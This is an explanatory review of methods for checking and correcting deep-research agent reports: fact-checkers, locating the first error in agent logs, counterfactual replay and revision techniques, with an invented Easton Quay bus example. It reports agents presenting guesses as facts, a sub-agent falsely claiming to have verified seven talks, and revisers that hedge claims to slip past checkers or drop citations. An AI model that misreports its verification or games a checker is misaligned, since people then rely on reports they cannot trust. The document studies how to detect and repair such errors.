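DeepFact's checker searches the web, summarises the documents it finds and runs follow-up queries about their details. Huang and colleagues report that it was right on 83.4% of the test claims. That was 14.3 percentage points ahead of the best research agent they adapted for checking and 24.9 points ahead of the best traditional fact-checker. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1. The share of unsupported claims caught can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

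| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | About 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | About 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | About 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | About 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88% | About 75% | $1.16 |

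About 61% of the test claims were supported, so a program that passed everything would have scored higher than SAFE and FIRE. Both read short search snippets and often reject a claim when they find nothing useful. GPT-Researcher has the opposite problem, accepting pages only loosely related to the claim.

The comparison probably favours DeepFact. Two versions of its checker challenged the experts in the last two rounds, so its arguments helped shape the labels that Huang and colleagues used to score it. GPT-Researcher, SAFE and FIRE did not influence the labels. This probably doesn't explain all of the 14-point lead, but the test would be fairer if none of the competing systems had influenced the labels. The checker also looks for evidence on the open web. Its score measures how well it judges claims against published research, and it might do better or worse when limited to an agent's log.

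Checking every claim in a 364-claim report, the average length in DEER's hand-annotated sample, would cost about $420 one claim at a time and $76 in groups of ten. Grouping raises the share of unsupported claims that the checker misses from 25% to about 44%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality from grouping as minor, and overall accuracy falls by only seven points, but nearly all of that loss is in unsupported claims.

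## Finding the step where an unsupported claim began

A sentence that fails the check may repeat something the agent accepted much earlier in the run. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. Early on, the agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship without checking most of the clues. It then looked for facts that might fit that match. One clue was about the year the losing player turned professional, and the agent matched it to the year Zhao Xintong did, even though he had won the final. It never went back to consider other matches.

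Most of the simpler model set-ups that checked this run for errors flagged only the most obvious one, the confusion of winner and loser. Correcting it would still have left the agent investigating the wrong match.

A claim may also change between its first appearance and the report. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five stages that all used the same model. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim fell from 74.7% after the first stage to 62.7% after the fifth. Searching the log for the report's exact wording can therefore miss the place where a claim began.

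### Mistakes that do not count

In TELBench, the paper's collection of test cases, annotators label each span of a run, where a span is a stretch with one local goal. They mark a span as an error if the agent introduces, relies on, reinforces or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects its answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses, tool faults and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count as errors by themselves.

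This rule is necessary because research involves many false starts. A search that returns nothing is not a claim, and a guess can help the agent choose its next search. The problem starts when the agent treats an empty result or a guess as evidence. For example, if the agent finds no traffic counts for Easton Quay, it would be wrong to conclude from this that free buses had no effect on traffic.

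Many real mistakes are harmless too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381. Only one error per run was the critical one that led to the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. In one case from this last group, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number. The runs came from benchmarks that also cover shopping and simulated household tasks, so the proportions may differ for research agents.

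### DRIFT on a short log

DRIFT, the method that the paper tests on TELBench, looks for errors by following claims through the log. It receives only the question and the text of the spans. Suppose the agent investigating Easton Quay's free buses had produced this log:

| Span | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searched for the effects of free buses. A newspaper snippet read "Cafés report busier Saturdays". |
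| 2 | It searched for traffic counts and found none. It noted: "Perhaps traffic fell by about 6%, as in other towns. Check." |
| 3 | It fetched the council's evaluation, which has passenger numbers but nothing about cars. It noted a 24% rise in passengers. |
| 4 | It noted: "Traffic fell by 6%. Next, work out how many cars that is." |
| 5 | It fetched a county page, which gave 20,000 cars a day before the scheme and mentioned that Sandford had voted against free buses. It calculated a fall of 1,200 cars a day. |
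| 6 | It wrote: "Passenger numbers rose by about 24%. Free buses took 1,200 cars a day off the town centre's roads and made its cafés busier. Sandford has since copied the scheme." |

DRIFT begins by reading the whole log and listing the claims that matter to the answer. Its entry for claim k has six parts:

$c_k = (a_k, i_k, b_k, U_k, \tau_k, \sigma_k)$

Here a is the text of the claim, i is the span where it enters, b is the span where it first matters, and U is the set of later spans that reuse it. The type τ is what the claim concerns, such as a calculation or a person's identity. The status σ is how firmly the agent holds the claim, from exploratory to finalised.

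For the traffic claim, i is span 2 and b is span 4, where the agent drops "perhaps" and plans its next step around the figure. Keeping the two spans separate stops DRIFT from counting the original guess as an error.

Next, DRIFT looks for evidence in the log and gives each claim one of four support statuses.

| Claim | Enters | First matters | Reused | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town-centre traffic fell by 6% | 2 | 4 | 5, 6 | Missing |
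| Passenger numbers rose by about 24% | 3 | 6 | – | Direct |
| Free buses made the cafés busier | 6 | 6 | – | Weak |
| Sandford copied the scheme | 6 | 6 | – | Conflicting |

Support is direct if the log establishes the decisive point, as the council's figures do for passengers. It is weak if the log has related evidence but lacks an important link. For example, according to the snippet, cafés were busier on Saturdays, but it doesn't identify free buses as the reason. Support is missing if nothing in the log establishes the claim, and conflicting if something contradicts it.

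The last step is to trace what the agent did with the doubtful claims. The traffic claim makes spans 4, 5 and 6 errors, and span 4 is the first. Span 5 correctly calculates 6% of 20,000 as 1,200, and the county page supports the 20,000, but the result also depends on the 6%, which the agent never found. If the agent had dropped the 6% before using it, the lack of support would not have mattered.

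Because the café and Sandford claims begin in the report itself, they add no earlier spans. DRIFT labels whole spans, so span 6 gets one error label for three different problems, even though its passenger figure is sound.

By design, DRIFT's prompts send too many doubtful claims to the final stage. Specialist prompts, such as one for calculations and one for evidence, then help to remove false alarms. The final prompt rarely adds a new span, so a claim missing from the original list is unlikely to be added later. The prompt for that list specifies only three to five claims, which may be enough for a question with one answer but not for a report with hundreds of statements. A report checker could instead start with the claims that failed and build an entry for each one.

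### How experts labelled the logs

The researchers built TELBench by running each of 465 tasks, drawn from three sets of research questions, with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks. They divided the resulting 2,790 logs into spans.

Two language models from different families proposed error spans for each log. Two experts from a pool of seven then checked the proposals against the full log, changed or added labels, and settled disagreements. Each expert in the pool spent more than 300 hours on the work. The experts could see the correct answer to each question, which is not available to DRIFT. They also saw the models' proposals highlighted in red, which may have influenced their labels.

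The experts found at least one error in 1,890 logs. The researchers chose 1,000 of these as test cases because they had clear evidence and stable boundaries between spans. The test cases average 11.95 spans each. The researchers classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard, where the hard ones tend to be longer, with subtler errors and more harmless exploration around them. Since every test case contains an error, TELBench can't measure how often a method raises a false alarm on a run without errors.

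In the full set of 2,790 logs, 97.3% of the failed runs contained an error, but so did 36.9% of the successful ones. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of sound research. The agent's false claim to have verified seven talks began in a sub-agent's report. The main agent accepted the claim, and the final report repeated it alongside the correct essay title.

Errors were much more common when agents made decisions than when they searched. Annotators marked 60.5% of decision-making spans and 51.8% of final-answer spans as errors, but only 2.9% of retrieval spans. The retrieval figure is low partly because failed searches don't count as errors. Even so, a reviewer short of time should probably read the agent's decisions before its searches.

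### How often DRIFT finds the errors

The researchers compared DRIFT with prompting a model once to read the whole run and list the error spans. The table shows each method's F1 for the error spans and its first-error accuracy, which is the share of runs in which it identifies exactly the right first span.

| Judge model | F1, single prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, single prompt | First error, DRIFT | First error, DRIFT, hard cases |
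|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% |

DRIFT is clearly better at finding the spans of a run that contain errors. On hard cases, about two thirds of the spans it flagged were errors, but it missed 59% to 69% of the error spans.

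Finding the first error is much harder. The single prompt did only slightly better than choosing a span at random, which would be right about 8% of the time in a run of 12. DRIFT's largest overall gain in first-error accuracy was 13.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the gains as up to 30 points in both error localisation and first-error accuracy.

The researchers also added DRIFT's steps one at a time. The list of claims produced the largest gain in F1. Checking support improved recall in particular, and adding dependency tracing gave the best overall results. The extra computation each step requires probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT used about 22,600 tokens per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that the researchers adapted to the task, used about 41,000 and reached an F1 of only 29.8%.

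Stronger judge models have not solved the problem. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 33 TELBench logs, using DRIFT's single prompt. GPT-5.5 found the first error in six logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in three. The judges tended to settle on a plausible explanation before reading everything, so the researchers told them to challenge their answers and open the spans they had not read. That raised the totals to eight and five. The gain is small, but the same instructions also helped on two other sets of long logs.

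The instructions mostly lowered accuracy on two sets of short logs, which the judges had usually read in full the first time. Raj and colleagues think repeated questioning made the judges abandon correct answers. So it seems sensible to make sure a judge has read every span, but not to keep asking it to reconsider.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first error in written reasoning. Two neighbouring steps were often both reasonable choices, so some misses are less serious than they look from the scores. When the models also received the answer to the problem, they missed fewer faulty pieces of reasoning, but they flagged a step after the first error in 35% of all cases, up from 21%. A judge that knows which sentence in a report is wrong may likewise flag a later repetition of the error, so a reviewer should read backwards from the flagged span.

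People find long runs difficult too. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for the critical step in failed runs. The annotators agreed closely on runs averaging 29 steps (κ = 0.91), but less closely on coding runs averaging 120 steps (κ = 0.67).

### Checking each agent's output against its input

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a simpler test for systems with several agents, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. If a sub-agent's summary turns £2.1 million for 2023–24 into "£2.1 million a year", the sub-agent introduced the error, and a main agent that copies the summary correctly has only passed it on.

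In a research system called AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of these were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. Only the agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes.

This test can find where unsupported content entered, and the checker doesn't have to judge whether that content mattered later. It needs a record of exactly what each agent received, and it can't distinguish two steps by the same agent unless the log also separates their inputs. If a report checker has such a record, this test is probably easier to start with. DRIFT's list is more useful when one agent did all the work and gradually came to treat a guess as fact in its notes.

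### Error chains in DeepHalluBench

Zhan and colleagues look for patterns across many runs by linking the errors that DeepHalluBench finds into a graph. Each node is an unsupported claim or a faulty action. An arrow from A to B means B may depend on A, and following the arrows backwards leads to the source errors.

The method draws an arrow between two claims if an entailment model predicts with high confidence that one follows from the other. It draws an arrow from a claim to an action if a language model judges that the agent planned the action based on that claim. For example, an arrow would run from "traffic fell by 6%" to the agent's plan to calculate the number of cars.

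The graphs cover only the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, whose logs contained enough intermediate work. The researchers divided each run into three equal parts. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the source errors were in the first part. Salesforce's agent had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last part.

Zhan and colleagues describe the pattern in Gemini and OpenAI as early cascading and recommend correcting errors sooner. That is sensible advice, but the 57% is weaker evidence than it looks. A source has to come before the error it leads to. If two errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third about 56% of the time:

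$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$

This comparison is only rough, because real errors are not spread evenly and one source can have several later errors. The differences between the three agents are more informative, because the same ordering rule applies to all of them.

Few planned actions in the benchmark were based on earlier unsupported claims (1.1% for Gemini, 0.9% for Salesforce and 0.6% for OpenAI). Many of the arrows therefore probably join claims to other claims, and these are the arrows that rely on entailment.

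Entailment does not show that one claim caused another. Suppose the agent notes in span 4 that traffic fell by 6%, and the same figure appears in the report. The note entails the sentence in the report, but the model may have remembered the figure from training, in which case it would have written the sentence without the note. Two claims can also match because the agent misread the same page twice. The paper's main text accurately calls the arrows "potential" dependencies, but an appendix calls them causal. The annotators who audited 20 logs checked these dependencies, but they too were reading finished logs.

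### What would show a cause

*AgentHallu* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would turn a wrong result into a right one. Testing this directly means correcting the step and running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a completed log is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They call for restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing only the suspected part of its history and letting it continue.

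For the bus report, a tester could restore the run to the end of span 4, delete the note about traffic and the earlier guess, and continue the run several times. The tester would also need to do this with both notes in place. A single rerun of each version proves little because the model's choices vary between runs. If the 6% appeared in most reports with the notes and in hardly any without them, the notes probably caused the claim.

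In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 141 failed attempts to answer questions about proteins. Their system replaced false claims with corrected ones, kept the earlier context fixed and reran the later steps. The answer became correct in 65 cases (46%). The system could try different sets of corrections until one worked, so some of these successes may have been luck. Rerunning the same cases without corrections would show how many.

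*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, so it does not show how well the method would work on a long research run.

Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Depending on the failure rate, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 or 20 of the 24 cases. The saved files were identical, but they left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position removed the differences. Research agents are harder still to restore, because search results change and a model's host may not allow exact replay. The pages stored in the log can replace the live web only until the agent makes a new search.

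Few reviewers will want to do all this for one sentence, and they usually don't need to. A reviewer who opens span 4 of the bus log and reads backwards can quickly see that the 6% began as a guess and that no page confirmed it. A suggested starting point saves time even if it is a span or two late, provided the reviewer can keep reading.

An automatic system that attributes errors to a particular step, model or sub-agent must be much more accurate. Even with DRIFT, the suggested first error was wrong in at least three quarters of the test cases, so a developer who changed an agent based on it would often fix the wrong part.

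## Revising the report from the verdicts

After the checker gives its verdicts, a person or a model still has to decide what to do about each failed claim, edit the report, and make sure the edits haven't added errors.

### An action for each verdict

| Verdict | First action | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed | Replace the citation with the page that supports the claim | If the cited page gives a different figure, report both |
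| Supported but uncited | Add the citation | – |
| Partly supported, or stronger than the passage | Narrow the claim or restore the source's hedge | Delete the unsupported part |
| Contradicted | Correct the claim from the passage | If sources disagree, describe the disagreement |
| No support in the log | Search again | Mark the claim as unverified if readers need it, otherwise delete it |
| Page text missing | Fetch the page again | Mark the claim as unchecked |

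A replacement citation should come from the pages in the log. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to nonexistent sources from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. A model that writes a new citation from memory can make either mistake. A page the agent fetched during the run at least existed then, and the checker has already compared its text with the claim.

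A claim should be hedged only when the source passage is uncertain. If no passage supports a 6% fall in traffic, "Traffic may have fallen by 6%" still contains a figure that nobody can trace, and it is better to tell the reader that the evidence is missing. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) forbids its agent to fill in unknown figures or dates from common sense. The agent may only look again at the evidence it has, or state in the report that the evidence is insufficient and how this affects the findings.

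Suppose the agent had written this paragraph about Easton Quay:

> Easton Quay's buses became free in March 2023, and passenger numbers rose by about 24% in the first year (council evaluation). The scheme cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24 (council evaluation) and made the town's cafés busier (newspaper article). Car traffic in the town centre fell by 6%. The scheme won a national transport award, and the neighbouring town of Sandford has since copied it.

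After revision, it might read:

> Easton Quay's buses became free in March 2023, and passenger numbers rose by about 24% in the first year (council evaluation). The scheme cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24 (operator's annual report). A newspaper reported that cafés were busier on Saturdays (newspaper article). The research for this report found no figures on changes in town centre traffic. The neighbouring town of Sandford voted against free buses (county transport page).

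| Original claim | Passage in the log | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme cost £2.1 million | Operator's annual report: "The council paid £2.1 million for the scheme in 2023–24." | Replace the citation |
| The scheme made cafés busier | Newspaper snippet: "Cafés report busier Saturdays" | Narrow the claim to Saturdays and remove the cause |
| Traffic fell by 6% | None, even after a second search | Remove the figure and tell readers about the gap |
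| The scheme won an award | None, even after a second search | Delete |
| Sandford copied the scheme | County page: "Sandford's council voted against free buses." | Correct the claim and cite the page |

The traffic and award claims failed the check in the same way but get different edits. Readers who want to know what the scheme achieved will look for its effect on traffic, so the gap is worth reporting. The award claim can be removed because nothing else in the report depends on it. The first sentence passed, so it stays unchanged.

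### RARR and what followed it

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, made this kind of revision work on text from any language model. An earlier system, EFEC, also found evidence and then edited, but it depended on training with Wikipedia passages. RARR needs only a web search, a large language model and a few worked examples in its prompts. It has four steps:

1. The model writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the program pools the questions.
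2. For each question, the program fetches five web pages, cuts them into snippets of four sentences and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. The model compares the answer that the text implies with the answer that the snippet implies.
4. If the answers differ, the model picks out the words to change and edits them. Otherwise it leaves the text alone.

In one of the prompt's examples, a text about the nasal cycle states that people switch nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. A snippet gives an average of about two hours, so the model changes the time and leaves the other sentences unchanged.

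RARR has two aims, better attribution and little change to the text. Attribution is the average share of sentences that human annotators can fully attribute to the evidence, using the "according to" test. Preservation has two parts. Annotators decide whether the revised text y keeps the intent of the original x, and a program counts the edits:

$\mathrm{Pres}_{\mathrm{Lev}}(x, y) = \max\left(1 - \dfrac{\mathrm{Lev}(x, y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$

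Lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y. Correcting "£3.1 million" to "£2.1 million" in a sentence of 52 characters gives 1 − 1/52, or 0.98. Deleting the whole sentence gives 0. The preservation score is the result of this calculation if the revision completely keeps the original intent, and 0 otherwise.

Attribution and preservation are both necessary because either is easy to achieve alone. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the text with any retrieved document, since a document always supports itself. An editor could also get perfect preservation by changing nothing. They therefore combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. RARR also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

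Using this method to check a report against the agent's log requires two changes. The search should start with the pages in the log, because a web search can find support that the agent never saw. The editor must also be able to mark or delete a claim. RARR edits only when a snippet disagrees with the text, so it would probably leave the claim about the award in the report if no page mentioned awards.

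*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) presents FIDES, a successor to RARR. In one test with GPT-3.5, revision raised one of RARR's attribution scores from 0.384 to 0.519 and the same score for FIDES from 0.608 to 0.617. FIDES already led before revision, so its advantage in that test seems to have come more from better evidence than from better editing.

Some methods from 2026 repair one claim at a time, others send the agent back to work before it finishes, and others change how it drafts the report.

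### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) has the most careful comparison of repairs. The researchers took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content and split them into 7,926 claims. A verifier compared each claim with the source and sent 3,014 for repair. One version of the system deleted these claims, another tried to replace them with text from the source, and a third asked a model to rewrite them. If a rewrite failed its check, the system tried source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

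In one example, an answer included the statement that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the statement removed both claims, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported one.

Three language models then judged the repaired answers. The table gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1:

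| | No repair | Delete | Use source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged to contain unsupported content | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the four versions in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable. Llama flagged unsupported content in 78% of the unrepaired answers that human annotators had marked as clean, and Gemma, another judge, did so in 98%. The study had no human ratings of the repaired answers, so it can't show which version readers would prefer.

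When a passage supports only part of a claim in a research report, rewriting the claim looks like a better default than deleting it, because rewriting keeps information that deletion would lose. Deletion has a lower error rate partly because it leaves fewer claims that could be wrong.

### How revision adds errors

Rewriting can put a new error into the sentence it was meant to fix, so Mulakkayala and colleagues checked every proposed edit. A program looked for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source, and the verifier judged the new text. Of the 1,686 rewrites the model proposed, 913 passed. Many of the rejected rewrites were probably wrong.

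The check compares the rewrite with the source but not with the original claim, so it can't catch a change of subject. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual". The version that used source text replaced this with a sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supports the new sentence, but the sentence doesn't describe the ambiance. A reviewer should therefore also check whether the edited sentence still covers the subject of the original.

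Revision can also remove true content, because any false flag can lead to a deletion. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. The version that only deleted claims kept, on average, about 75% of each clean answer's text. Some of the deleted text may have contained errors that the annotators missed, but only 40% of the verifier's flags matched a passage that people had marked as unsupported, so much of it was probably correct. Searching again before deleting can save a true claim, but only if the search finds the evidence. The county's traffic counts show a 6% fall in Easton Quay, but the second search did not find them, so the revised paragraph lost a correct figure.

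Searching again is also risky because a page found afterwards may fit the claim without being good evidence for it. A query such as "Easton Quay traffic fell 6%" tends to return pages that repeat the figure, perhaps for a different town or period. RARR's prompts turn statements into questions that don't contain the expected answer, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" A reviewer could likewise search for "Easton Quay town centre traffic counts" and read the whole page, including anything that weakens the claim. The log should show that the agent fetched this page after writing the draft, so that nobody mistakes it for the claim's original source.

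An editor can also avoid failures by hedging everything. "Buses may have carried around 1.31 million passengers" is harder to reject than the exact figure, but the council's evaluation gives the figure without hedging. A checker that skips hedged sentences, as DeepHalluBench does, would even reward the change by leaving the claim out of its count.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) has a useful test for whether a rewrite changes a paragraph's claims. A language model lists the claims in the original paragraph, then reads the rewrite without knowing which model produced it. It labels each claim with what happened to it, such as kept, strengthened or weakened. If several labels apply, it picks the one that describes the biggest change. When the test is applied to a revised report, every claim that passed the original check should be labeled kept.

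The editor's instructions should therefore warn against overstatement without encouraging vagueness. Singha Roy and colleagues, for example, instructed a report writer to state the conditions in which a finding holds, point out where sources disagree instead of silently choosing a side, and say when the sources don't support a conclusion. Following these instructions requires specific information, so adding "may" to every sentence would not be enough.

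### What happens when an agent revises its own report

The simplest way to revise a report is to send the corrections to the agent that wrote it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen et al., first released in January 2026) tested how well five research agents revise their reports when given corrections.

The research questions came from three collections in which experts had listed the points that a good report should cover. Each agent wrote a report, and a judge model marked each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered. Another model then turned one missing point into a request like one a user might send. In separate tests, the agent received a request about formatting, or just an instruction to reflect on its report and revise it.

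The main measure of damage is the break rate, the share of points at least partly covered in the old report that score lower in the new one. The table shows the results after one request for missing content. The last column shows the change in the share of cited claims that their sources support, averaged over the three collections.

| Agent | Requests fully met | Break rate | Change in citation support |
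|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −14.5 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | −19.5 points |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | −6.9 points |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | Not measured |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −4.8 points |

The agents nearly always added what the user asked for but damaged other parts of the report. At the average break rate of 31%, a report that covered 20 points would lose all or part of about six while gaining the one requested. Even formatting requests, which should not affect content, had an average break rate of 21%.

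Asking the agent to reflect did less damage to content, with an average break rate of 13%. But Sonar's citation support fell by 56 to 67 points, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

The losses continued over several rounds. Sonar's report met 90% of the requests after the first revision, but only 66% of all the requests received by the third, although the earlier ones remained in Sonar's input. Coverage rose and the break rate fell when more requests were sent at once, which is a good reason to collect all the corrections from a log check and apply them in a single pass.

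Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the request into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model with web search.

| OpenAI's agent, request for missing content | Break rate | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6% | −22.2 points |
| Edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 points |
| Separate reviser | 10.7% | −30.4 points |

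Both remedies protected the content but increased the loss of citation support. With DR Tulu, the edit plan turned a loss of 4.1 points into a gain of 1.3, but the separate reviser doubled the loss. A revised report can therefore look more complete even though its citations are less reliable.

These figures may not apply exactly to corrections from a log check. The requests mostly asked for new material, which requires more rewriting than changing a number or a citation. Part of the break rate may also come from the judge scoring the same content differently the second time. The agents mostly used small or older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the losses are large enough that asking an agent for a full new version is a bad way to fix a few sentences.

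It is safer to have the model propose a replacement for each failed sentence and an ordinary program insert it. The program can also confirm that every other sentence and citation is unchanged. This prevents accidental damage outside the edited sentences, where Chen and colleagues found most of the problems.

### Rechecking and stopping

Even a small edit can affect other parts of the report. If the traffic figure goes, so must a later statement that free buses took 1,200 cars a day off the roads. The recheck should therefore cover three things:

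- The checker extracts the claims from each edited sentence again and compares them with the log, as if they were new.
- It rechecks every calculation and conclusion that relied on an edited claim.
- A program confirms that the rest of the text has not changed.

If an edit fails, the model can try again, but the number of attempts needs a limit. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence 20% of the time, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent. The chance that at least one of n unsupported rewrites passes is

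$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$

If a judge wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a sentence that stays unsupported through each rewrite has a 36% chance of being accepted within two attempts and a 67% chance within five. Even if the mistakes are not fully independent, repeated rewriting favours sentences that happen to get past the judge.

Masimov and colleagues similarly distinguish convergence from correctness in their study of medical answers. Their correction loop "converges" when the final version contains no refuted claim, which does not guarantee that the answer is correct. They also limit the number of rounds and label each flagged claim by its outcome: it ended up correct, survived in a weaker form, became wrong through rewriting, stayed unchanged despite the refutation, or was still refuted when the rounds ran out. Another label covers claims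 that ended differently in different runs. These labels are worth copying because a count of remaining flags would treat a corrected claim and a newly wrong one that the checker missed as equal successes.

For a research report, two rounds are probably enough. If a claim still fails after that, the editor should mark it as unverified, delete it or pass it to a person. Revision should stop once every failed claim has an accepted edit or a label, because a final polish would mean checking everything again. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* instructs its agent to finish when the report passes review and not to "polish" it by rewriting.

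A record of the edits makes mistaken ones easier to undo. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoPaper, a paper-writing system that records a hedge level and a revision action for each sentence. For the café sentence, such a record might show that the original stated a cause, that the new version only reports what a newspaper wrote, and that the action was to narrow the claim. A reviewer could then search for every sentence that became more cautious and check whether its source justified the change. The evidence that AutoPaper works well is limited. Yao and colleagues report three case analyses but write that these don't establish general improvements in reliability, efficiency or quality.

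### Feedback before the agent finishes

Editing the text won't help if the agent investigated the wrong snooker match. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, had two annotators mark the mistakes in an agent's failed runs. The most common kind of mistake, out of 555, was in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. The agent needs to do more research to correct mistakes like these.

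The DeepVerifier system sends its criticism back to the agent. A model first summarises the agent's log step by step, recording which source the agent visited and what it found there. The model then compares the summary with a list of common failures and writes follow-up questions about the weak points, such as whether a source states a particular claim. A second agent answers these questions by searching the web, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). If the score is 1 or 2, the first agent tries again with specific instructions. The process ends when an answer scores 3 or 4, or when the agent reaches the retry limit.

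Asking specific questions made the verifier much better at catching wrong answers. The published percentages imply these counts for 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong:

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Agent without separate follow-up questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| Model that writes questions but doesn't look up the answers | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

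With capable commercial models, the feedback raised accuracy by 8–11% on harder parts of GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and by 3–6% on XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese set of search questions. But DeepVerifier accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers, and in those cases the loop would stop with the wrong answer in place. It also rejected 10 right answers, which the agent might then replace with wrong ones. These tests used questions with a single answer. A report with hundreds of claims would need many more follow-up questions, and a retry could damage parts that were already sound.

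DeepVerifier runs after the agent has an answer, while *DeepRewind* (2026) intervenes earlier, when an agent is about to commit to a claim without enough evidence, and can return the run to a previous point. It raised recall of the expected findings by 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1, averaged over several models and two benchmarks.

DeepRewind addresses the common problem of agents adopting a claim too early. When the researchers gave a GPT-4o agent early evidence that supported a planted claim, the agent without DeepRewind avoided adopting the claim prematurely in only 43.8% of runs. DeepRewind's average gains are modest, and even the best results had recall of only about 40%. Early intervention may reduce the number of claims that need repair, but the finished report still needs a check.

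### Changing the writer

Many unsupported claims first appear when the agent writes the report, so another option is to change that step. In the system studied in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, the writer can draw on a plan, short research notes and a list of verified web addresses. The plan usually has no citations, so a fact can reach the writer without its source, and the writer then has to guess which page to cite.

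*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduces ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the retrieved pages, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims linked to their sources. For the bus report, ClaimWriter would start with "the council paid £2.1 million in 2023–24" already linked to the operator's annual report, and it would have no linked fact about a national award.

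Wu replaced only the writer in three existing research systems. Hallucination, measured by a claim-level audit called ClaimProbe, fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. For example, a hallucination rate of 20% of claims would fall to between about 4% and 8%. Recall of the facts a report needed rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same.

The rise in recall is the more impressive result, because deleting doubtful claims can reduce hallucination but can't add missing facts. Only the writer changed, so better searching is unlikely to explain the gains. The main reason for caution is that the same paper introduced both the writer and the audit. An audit based on links between claims and evidence may favour a writer that works from such links, so a test with an independent checker would be valuable.

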